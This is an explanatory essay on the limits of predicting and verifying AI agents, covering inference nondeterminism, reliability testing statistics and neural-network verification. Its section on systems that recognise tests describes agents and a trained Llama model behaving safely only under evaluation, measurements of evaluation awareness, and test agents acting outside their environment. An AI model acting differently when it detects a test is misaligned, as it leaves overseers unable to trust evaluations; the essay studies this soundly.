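In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson edited an online debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could still predict a good deal about a world with superhuman minds. Yampolskiy quotes both at length.

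Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people might be able to predict much more from the superintelligences' values. Very advanced technology would let superintelligences reshape the world, so it would tend towards containing as much as possible of whatever they valued. People could then predict the outcome by working out which values the creators of the first superintelligence would have.

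The last prediction depends on the creators giving the system the values they intend. Whether they have done so is one of the main things people would want to verify, so Bostrom's argument can't provide that assurance. It does show that people can know a lot about where an agent's actions will lead without being able to foresee the actions themselves.

Yampolskiy himself makes a prediction of this sort. He writes that an agent's final goals can be arbitrary but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share certain instrumental goals, which help achieve almost any other goal. He thinks these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. If he is right, people already know one important goal of every superintelligence.

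Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Another passage that Yampolskiy quotes gives an example from chemistry. People know the rules of chemistry and their basis in physics well enough to be confident, without imagining what an agent might try, that even an arbitrarily smart one couldn't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

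Predictions that an agent won't do something physically impossible come closest to what verification provides, because they hold however intelligent the agent is. But physics rules out very little of what people fear from AI, since poisoning a reservoir and stealing a password, for example, are both physically possible.

Proofs about programs can exclude more specific things. No agent will find an even prime number greater than 2. Likewise, if engineers have proved that a program writes to only one folder whatever its input, no agent will find an input that makes it write elsewhere, as long as the machine runs the program as the proof assumes. An intelligent agent would do better to look for a way to make that assumption false, for example by exploiting a hardware fault. So the more capable the agent, the more carefully engineers have to check the assumptions of their proofs.

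## Repeatable programs and predictable programs

Most people who use language models encounter a simpler kind of unpredictability than Yampolskiy's when they ask the same question twice and get two different answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts deterministic traditional software with AI agents, which it calls "fundamentally reactive and non-deterministic". Removing this variation would not necessarily make a model predictable, because a program can give the same output every time it gets the same input without anyone being able to foresee what that output will be.

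### What counts as the input

Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. A model here is a description of a system, such as a set of equations. Whether it is deterministic depends on what we count as its input and its behaviour.

Suppose a program shows a number from 1 to 6 when someone presses a button, using a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The program is nondeterministic if its input is only the button press, because the same press can give a 2 or a 5, but it is deterministic if the input includes the seed. Either way, a player who doesn't know the seed can't predict the next number. If we record only whether the number is between 1 and 6, the result is the same every time, whatever we count as the input.

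### A deterministic process that is hard to predict

The logistic map is a standard example from chaos theory. It starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 and makes no rounding errors will get the same sequence.

Suppose that we know the starting number only to within 10<sup>−15</sup>. The error doubles on average at each step, and 2<sup>50</sup> is about 10<sup>15</sup>, so after about 50 steps the error is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. Reducing the initial error to 10<sup>−30</sup> extends this to only about 100 steps, and predicting a million steps would take about 300,000 correct decimal places.

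This differs from the difficulty with Rule 30, where we know the starting row exactly but nobody knows a shortcut to the centre column. The logistic map has a shortcut. If the starting number is sin²*θ*, the number after *n* steps is sin²(2<sup>*n*</sup>*θ*). The formula doesn't help much, because it also multiplies any error in *θ* by 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

We can still prove some facts about every step. Since 4*x*(1 − *x*) equals 1 − (2*x* − 1)², a number between 0 and 1 always leads to another number between 0 and 1. By induction, the sequence never leaves that range, even though we can't say where in the range it will be after 100 steps.

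Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to draw a further limit on AI from chaos. He starts from a standard formula for the number of steps *T* over which a prediction stays within a tolerance *δ*:

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*δ* / *Cε*)

Here *ε* is the initial error, *λ* measures how fast errors grow, and *C* is a constant. For the logistic map *λ* is ln 2, and setting *δ* and *C* to 1 again gives 50 steps. Ganguly himself claims that no AI agent can work out this horizon for its own predictions in every chaotic environment. He argues that the agent would have to check its predictions over unlimited time, a requirement he relates to the halting problem.

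His argument doesn't establish the claim, because he doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into an environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program halts. His formula also counts against the comparison with the halting problem, which is hard because nobody can say in advance how long to wait. The formula sets a limit on how long the predictions can stay accurate, so an agent that knows *λ* and *C* would have to check only the steps up to that limit. Some version of the claim may be true of agents that have to find *λ* and *C* for arbitrary environments.

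Even then, an agent could bound the error in particular cases. One step of the logistic map can at most quadruple an error, so an initial error of 10<sup>−15</sup> stays below a thousandth for at least 19 steps, if the agent adds no rounding errors of its own. Ganguly also suggests that long replies from language models drift for similar reasons, but he calls this illustrative rather than empirical.

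### Why the same prompt gets different replies

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *y<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*y<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*y<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is now a setting known as the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can get many replies. Like the dice program, it can repeat its choices if it starts from the same seed.

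The formula has no value at a temperature of 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token. Replies to the same prompt still often vary, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Language models often use a much coarser 16-bit format called BF16, which stores 1.00012 as 1.

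Such differences matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice. At one point in the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The replies used different words there, and each word influenced the rest of its reply.

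The order of the additions changes because companies process users' requests in batches to save time, and the chips split up the arithmetic differently depending on the size of the batch. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and others identified this as the main cause of varying replies. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

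*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum of the post with the same title, points out that the system is deterministic if the whole batch counts as the input. This is a practical example of Lee's point. The reply looks random to users because they supply only part of the input and can't see the rest.

### How much the replies vary

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models from 2023 and 2024 the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

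The wording varied much more than the answers. On a task about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of the questions, but it produced the same text all ten times for only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer every time for half the questions and didn't produce the same text every time for any of them. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines, without the usual time-saving measures, its replies were repeatable.

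Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the setup, running each model in 12 settings that combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's accuracy with BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, compared with zero with the more precise 32-bit format. Each problem changed the score by more than three points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the same model's BF16 replies diverged at some point, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. People could have predicted its score on the larger set fairly well without being able to predict the wording of its replies.

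The replies also diverge suddenly, whereas two runs of the logistic map drift apart gradually. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a model's replies to requests run one at a time with its replies to the same requests run in batches. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, but almost nothing matched after the first difference. Rounding errors usually have no visible effect until one of them reverses a close choice between two tokens.

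### Making the replies repeatable

He and his colleagues fixed the problem by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. According to the forum summary, they sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies with the standard software, but only one with theirs. With the fix, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

Other engineers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar method in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above 0.

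Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 leaves the fast arithmetic alone and checks its results:

1. The model generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. The system processes those tokens again in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the second calculation chooses the same tokens, the system releases them to the user.
4. If a token differs, the system keeps everything before it, puts in the token from the second calculation, discards the rest and continues from there.

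This lets the operator limit the slowdown to the requests that need repeatable replies. In one test, 11 requests were running at once and only one needed repeatability. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, reducing total throughput from 931 tokens a second to 415. With LLM-42, total throughput was 911 tokens a second.

More recent methods may make the slowdown small enough to ignore. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already available. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports identical results on three types of chip for the multiplications that make up most of a model's work.

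Some existing methods are less deterministic than their names suggest. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, still gave different scores when the researchers varied other conditions, such as whether the software processed a long prompt in one piece or several. The paper also defines determinism for the whole system and describes a system whose designers verified it against that definition. Determinism is a requirement that compares runs, like the requirement that a program keep a PIN secret, and engineers can try to prove it as they would any other requirement.

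*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit, and the evidence supports this. So the variation that users notice at a temperature of 0 does not support step 2 of the argument, which requires unpredictability that nobody can remove.

### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes mistakes easier to find. A regression test reruns old cases after a software change to check that what used to work still does. Huo and colleagues point out that an AI agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time although nobody has changed the agent, so developers can't tell whether the failure comes from a defect or from chance. With a repeatable system, they can rerun the failure as often as they need to. An auditor can also replay the run in which an agent caused damage, provided that someone recorded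 everything the agent received, including web pages and replies from other programs.

The auditor also needs the same model, and companies often change theirs. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), one study found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

But knowing that a model is repeatable isn't enough to predict its reply to a prompt that nobody has tried. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of 20 tokens each. If the model is repeatable, each prompt has exactly one reply, but we still don't know what it is. If one of these prompts leads a repeatable agent to delete a customer's files, the agent will do so every time it receives that prompt.

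Replies to similar prompts are a less useful guide when small changes in wording can have large effects. Cooper and colleagues found an example in a Llama model whose standard template inserts the current date into the instructions before the user's message. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone altered the outputs for up to 37.6% of the prompts, which looked like a hardware fault. They counted any difference in the text, so many of these replies may have been equally good.

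Larger changes to a prompt can also raise or lower accuracy. In Atil and colleagues' tests, adding three worked examples raised GPT-3.5's median accuracy at recognising geometric shapes from 15.2% to 59.6%. Adding five examples lowered the larger Llama model's median accuracy on the college mathematics questions from 58% to 54.5%.

Making a model repeatable leaves only one possible reply to each prompt. A proof about the model still has to cover every prompt, and it could allow several acceptable replies to each, as with Dijkstra's program.

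*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) applies this idea to companies that use AI agents to write software. The paper treats two results as equivalent if they agree in everything that later stages of the work depend on, such as how the code behaves in tests and which files it changes. An agent may write a different program on every run, and the company uses a fixed check to decide whether to adopt it. Mandl and colleagues add that a check at the end may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

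## What tests show about behaviour not yet observed

An engineer who cannot prove that an AI agent always meets its specification can still test it and estimate how often it will fail. The estimate describes the failure rate over many runs, so the engineer doesn't need to predict what the agent will do in any one of them. Whether the estimate can replace a proof depends on how rare failures must be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

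### What a clean record shows

Suppose that an agent fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect another. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For small *p* this is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which equals 5% when *pn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

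An agent that passes 1,000 trials without a failure has a failure rate of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. It could still fail 3,000 times in its first million real tasks. One failure among the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

The rule assumes that the testers notice every failure, that nobody changes the agent afterwards, and that the trials are independent samples of the situations the agent will meet in use. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, running that prompt 1,000 times counts as one trial. Testers who gave an agent a thousand exam questions would learn little about how it deals with angry customers.

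A program that always treats the same input in the same way can still have a meaningful failure probability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why. Software doesn't wear out, and it handles each input either correctly or incorrectly. But its surroundings supply the inputs in an order that nobody controls, so the failures appear to come at random. If the agent also picks its words at random, that adds another source of chance, but the calculation stays the same.

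Recognising a failure is harder with AI agents than with most software, because one request can have many acceptable answers. Huo and colleagues add that developers have no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. They cite evidence that only about 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern matters such as security, privacy and performance. Passing the other tests does not establish an upper limit on how often an agent will leak a password.

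### One failure in a billion hours

A well-known requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a critical system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. The official requirement excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable when engineers set numerical limits for everything else.

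By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure to show that a system meets this requirement. Testing a single copy of the system would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter case, a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

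Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper. A company that ran a million of them at once could collect 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours in about four months. But it would have to give each copy realistic work and check the results for failures. Butler and Finelli noted that even with ordinary software, checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

Testers normally correct the bugs they find, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement, using data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the removal of one bug to 0.08% after the removal of six. They extended each program's trend until it reached the required reliability, then calculated how long testers would need to find the last bug they had to remove. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

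Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

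A correction can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours has to restart after each correction. The same applies whenever a developer retrains an AI model.

Testing takes far less time for some systems. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method requires 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. This might apply to an emergency shutdown system that people rarely use, but not to an aircraft's flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

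Testing is therefore enough for some purposes. A shop that can accept one bad reply in 1,000 from its AI assistant needs about 3,000 representative trials without a failure. For extremely rare failures, engineers need evidence other than tests, such as a proof.

### Predicting success rates

Estimating a common outcome takes far fewer trials. If an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random, its long-run success rate is probably between about 77.5% and 82.5%.

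METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a model's success rates to estimate its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need for it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

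On tasks like METR's that take a person about three hours, the model should therefore succeed about four times in five. People can use this to decide which work to give it, even though they can't list the commands it will issue. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the longer figure is only a lower limit.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that gives up on a fifth of its tasks and one that deletes the user's files in a fifth of them have the same 80% success rate. To predict how often an agent will cause harm, testers have to count harmful acts separately, and if those acts are rare, they again need very many trials.

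### Predicting decisions in new circumstances

All these estimates assume that future tasks will be like past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from failure data collected in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what people can still infer if the agent is rational and competent.

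The agent is assumed to behave as though it had a world model, a description of what causes what. It is competent in the sense that its world model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where people observed it. It always picks the decision that will give the best results according to its world model, by a measure that the observers also know. The observers can see its decisions and the results but not its world model.

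Many world models may fit the observations but give different predictions for a new environment. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in that environment if people can rule out at least one decision because another is better under every world model that fits the observations. They call the agent strongly predictable if people can rule out all decisions but one.

Their main theorem gives an exact test for the case where the new environment fixes some condition, such as the patient's blood pressure, at a known value *z*. In its simplest form, each result is either good or bad and the agent knows nothing else about the case. People can then rule out decision *b* if and only if there is another decision *a* for which

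*P<sub>a</sub>*(*z*, good) + *P<sub>b</sub>*(*z*, bad) − 1 > 0

Here *P<sub>a</sub>*(*z*, good) is the proportion of observed cases with decision *a* in which the condition already had the value *z* and the result was good. *P<sub>b</sub>*(*z*, bad) is the corresponding proportion of bad results with decision *b*. The left-hand side is the smallest advantage *a* could have over *b* in the agent's view. If it is negative, *b* is better in some world model that fits the observations.

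Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the example, blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40% of the observed patients are at one of them. At that level, B works for every patient and A works for half. Doctors want to use the system for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

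The observations seem to favour B, but they show what happens at this blood pressure only for 40% of patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure changed, and the agent's world model could give any answer:

- At worst for B, the agent believes that B would work for none of the other 60% and A for all of them. It then expects B to work for 40% of all patients and A for 20% + 60% = 80%, so B's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.
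- At worst for A, it believes the opposite. It then expects A to work for 20% and B for 40% + 60% = 100%, so A's advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Neither number is above zero, so the observers can't rule out either treatment. They know everything about the agent's past behaviour but can't predict which of two options it will choose.

If 90% of the observed patients had already had this blood pressure, with the same success rates, the agent would expect B to work for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. The observers could then rule out A and, since only two treatments are available, know that the agent will choose B.

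When the decision doesn't affect the condition, neither proportion in the formula can be larger than the proportion of cases in which the condition already had the value *z*. The two can therefore add up to more than 1 only if the condition had that value in more than half the cases. So in this simple form, the theorem can rule out a decision only if the "new" condition was already the usual one.

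Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible world models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if people know only that something about the patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

The assumptions are also optimistic, because a real system might have learned to pursue something that only resembles the result its developers measure. If the medical AI uses its own measure of health, which counts a healthy patient as healthy at least 90% of the time, the limits on the two treatments' advantages fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the measured result, both limits fall to −1, the same as with no data.

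These results give Yampolskiy's conclusion some support that his own proof does not. They apply to agents of any intelligence, and they show that even complete knowledge of an agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it will choose next. But they limit only what can be inferred from behaviour, and a verification proof can also use the agent's program.

### Systems that can recognise a test

If an AI can tell when it is being tested, its test results may not show how it behaves in real use. Police would have the same problem if they measured traffic speeds only beside visible speed cameras. They would conclude that almost everyone obeys the limit, and more measurements at the same places would make them more confident without making their estimate more accurate.

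Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem. A policy is a rule that determines how likely a system is to take each action, given what has happened so far and any clues about its situation. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. The system's policy may depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
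3. There are two possible policies that behave identically in the tested situations and differently in others.

If two policies behave identically in a set of situations, no test confined to those situations can reveal which policy the system has, because both produce the same results with the same probabilities.

Most of this conclusion is already in the third assumption, and it applies to simple programs too. Tests can't distinguish a correct sorting program from one that fails on a single list nobody tried. If the testers choose lists at random from real use, however, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on how often the faulty program will fail. It gives no such limit for a system that reacts to a clue found only in tests, because the testers aren't sampling from real use, however many trials they run.

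Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In real use they are there only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way, while a conditional agent takes the safe route when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

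| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional agent did slightly better in the tests. It failed eight times in 100,000 runs, which would normally justify 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.015%. In real use, however, its failure rate was more than 3,000 times that limit.

He also trained a small Llama language model to behave in this way, printing one label when its instructions included a statement that it was being evaluated and another when they included a statement that it was in ordinary use. With the original statements, it printed the right label for every new prompt. When he reworded those statements, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and usually printed neither. The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording and not to the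 idea of a test. This experiment shows that someone can deliberately train a model to behave differently under test, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

Making tests look like real use would help, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the most that being in a test can change the probability of any action or group of actions. *I* is the amount of information, calculated using natural logarithms, that the system's observations provide about whether it is in a test. If *I* is zero, the system must behave the same way whether or not it is in a test. If *I* is 0.005, *V* can be as large as 10 percentage points.

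The formula gives little assurance about rare disasters. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in a million, *I* would have to be below 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, which is probably too small to measure.

Current tests are far less realistic than that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older ones.

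Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice by themselves, because they asked the question directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Other evidence suggests that some models do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals associated with recognising tests changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal signals of all six models it studied can be used to tell test prompts from real ones, though far from perfectly. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test that the results would have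 been unreliable.

More realistic tests may also be more dangerous, since an agent with access to real tools can do damage if the barriers around the test fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their test environment in ways the company had not foreseen.

A proof doesn't involve running the system, so it doesn't matter whether the system can recognise a test. To prove that the agent on the grid never steps in lava, an engineer would have to consider layouts with and without guardrails. The attempt would fail for the conditional agent, however well it had behaved in the tests.

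## What can be proved about a neural network and its surroundings

To prove that the agent on the grid never steps in lava, an engineer has to give the verifier three inputs:

- a model of the system, *S*, which here is the agent's program
- a model of its environment, *E*, which here is the set of layouts it might meet
- the property, Φ, which here is "the agent never steps in lava"

The verifier then tries to show that every execution that *S* can produce in *E* belongs to Φ. If the property is false, a good verifier can often find a counterexample, such as a layout in which the agent walks into the lava.

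All three inputs are easy to write down for a sorting program. For an AI agent operating in the world, the system *S* contains a very large neural network, the property Φ may be one that nobody knows how to define, and the environment *E* includes people.

### Finding the limits of a network's output

Many of the networks in verification research use an operation called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

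*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

Suppose that *x* can be any number from 0 to 1, and the specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps track only of the smallest and largest value each part could have:

1. ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1.
2. *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. The difference *y* is therefore between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

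These limits are correct but too loose to prove the specification. For *y* to reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds each term separately, even though both contain the same *x*.

We can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second term is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is larger, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 0.5, so the specification holds.

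The second case works because we kept each term as a formula in *x*, so *x* cancelled out. With intervals alone, we would have to cut that case into five pieces to bring the upper limit down to 0.6. Linear formulas can even make splitting into cases unnecessary here. ReLU(*z*) is never less than *z*, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 for every *x*. The best tools use linear limits like this one and split into cases when these limits are too loose.

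Splitting can take a lot of computation because each ReLU may double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, which is also the number of states in the 300-bit machine. Many of these cases never occur, and a tool can often handle a large group of cases at once.

No known method can verify every neural network quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of well-known problems. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to one of these problems, but every known method of finding a solution takes exponentially long in the worst case. A fast method for one problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

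One of these puzzles asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and every clause has to be true. We can turn it into a network by writing 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. For this clause, the network computes ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). The result is 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
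2. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these numbers over all the clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. The inputs might also be fractions. For each input *x*, the network therefore computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive if *x* is in between. The second output is the sum of these.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. A verifier that could quickly determine whether such an input exists for any given network could therefore quickly determine whether any formula of this kind has a solution.

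This limit is milder than undecidability, since a verifier with enough time could always finish. It also concerns the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools gave the right answer for each of 100 networks built in much the same way from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

### How large a network the tools can handle

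The competition, which has taken place every year since 2020, gives rival tools the same networks, properties and time limits. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 of them with proofs. Its results on five groups of problems were:

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Problems settled |
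|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on turns for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Planner for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan stays close to the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image keep its label | 160 of 200 |
| A larger image classifier, VGG16 | 138 million | As above | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | As above | 123 of 200 |

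The tools for checking the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, have improved a lot. Katz and colleagues' original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every problem within a limit of 116 seconds.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to just one pixel of the image, whereas the transformer problems excluded any that simple methods could solve. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLU. Most language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and some of their operations had been simplified to make them easier to verify.

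Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 transformer properties. Ladner and colleagues warn that this group of problems may not expose unsound tools, because its creators had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. A tool that approved every property would have scored equally well. On other problems, the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, so its perfect score is weak evidence. They also rejected one of the winner's answers. A program can have bugs even if the verification method it implements is sound.

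Many of these methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real chips round their results. If a proof shows that an output stays just below a limit, rounding could still push the real output above that limit.

Most widely used language models have billions of weights. One with three billion is about 20 times the size of VGG16 and 40,000 times the size of the vision transformers. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, so a proof about a whole reply would have to cover hundreds of runs, each depending on the tokens chosen before it. The tools have improved quickly, but their results so far give no reason to expect such a proof soon.

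### Saying what the system should do

The image problems in the competition have a precise specification. If *x* is an image and *x*′ is a changed version of it, the network must satisfy

if |*x<sub>i</sub>*′ − *x<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, then *x*′ gets the same label as *x*

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. For the vision transformers, *ε* is 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

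A network that labels every image "cat" satisfies this for every image and every *ε*. Testers therefore start from images whose correct labels they know, and the proof covers only images close to those. They would like to prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Proofs are easier for the electricity grid because engineers already have equations for it. They can say exactly how much power a line can carry, and a tool can then check whether the neural network's plan would overload it.

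Language is closer to the pedestrian problem. One group of problems in the competition uses two networks of about 4,000 weights each. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, found the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and stated the property to be checked, that the small network classifies every point in the box the same way. Of 1,080 such properties, 418 were true and 662 were false.

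The box is a precise substitute for "sentences with the same meaning", which nobody has managed to define. Even if the property is false, the network may classify every real sentence in the box correctly, because the point where it fails may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

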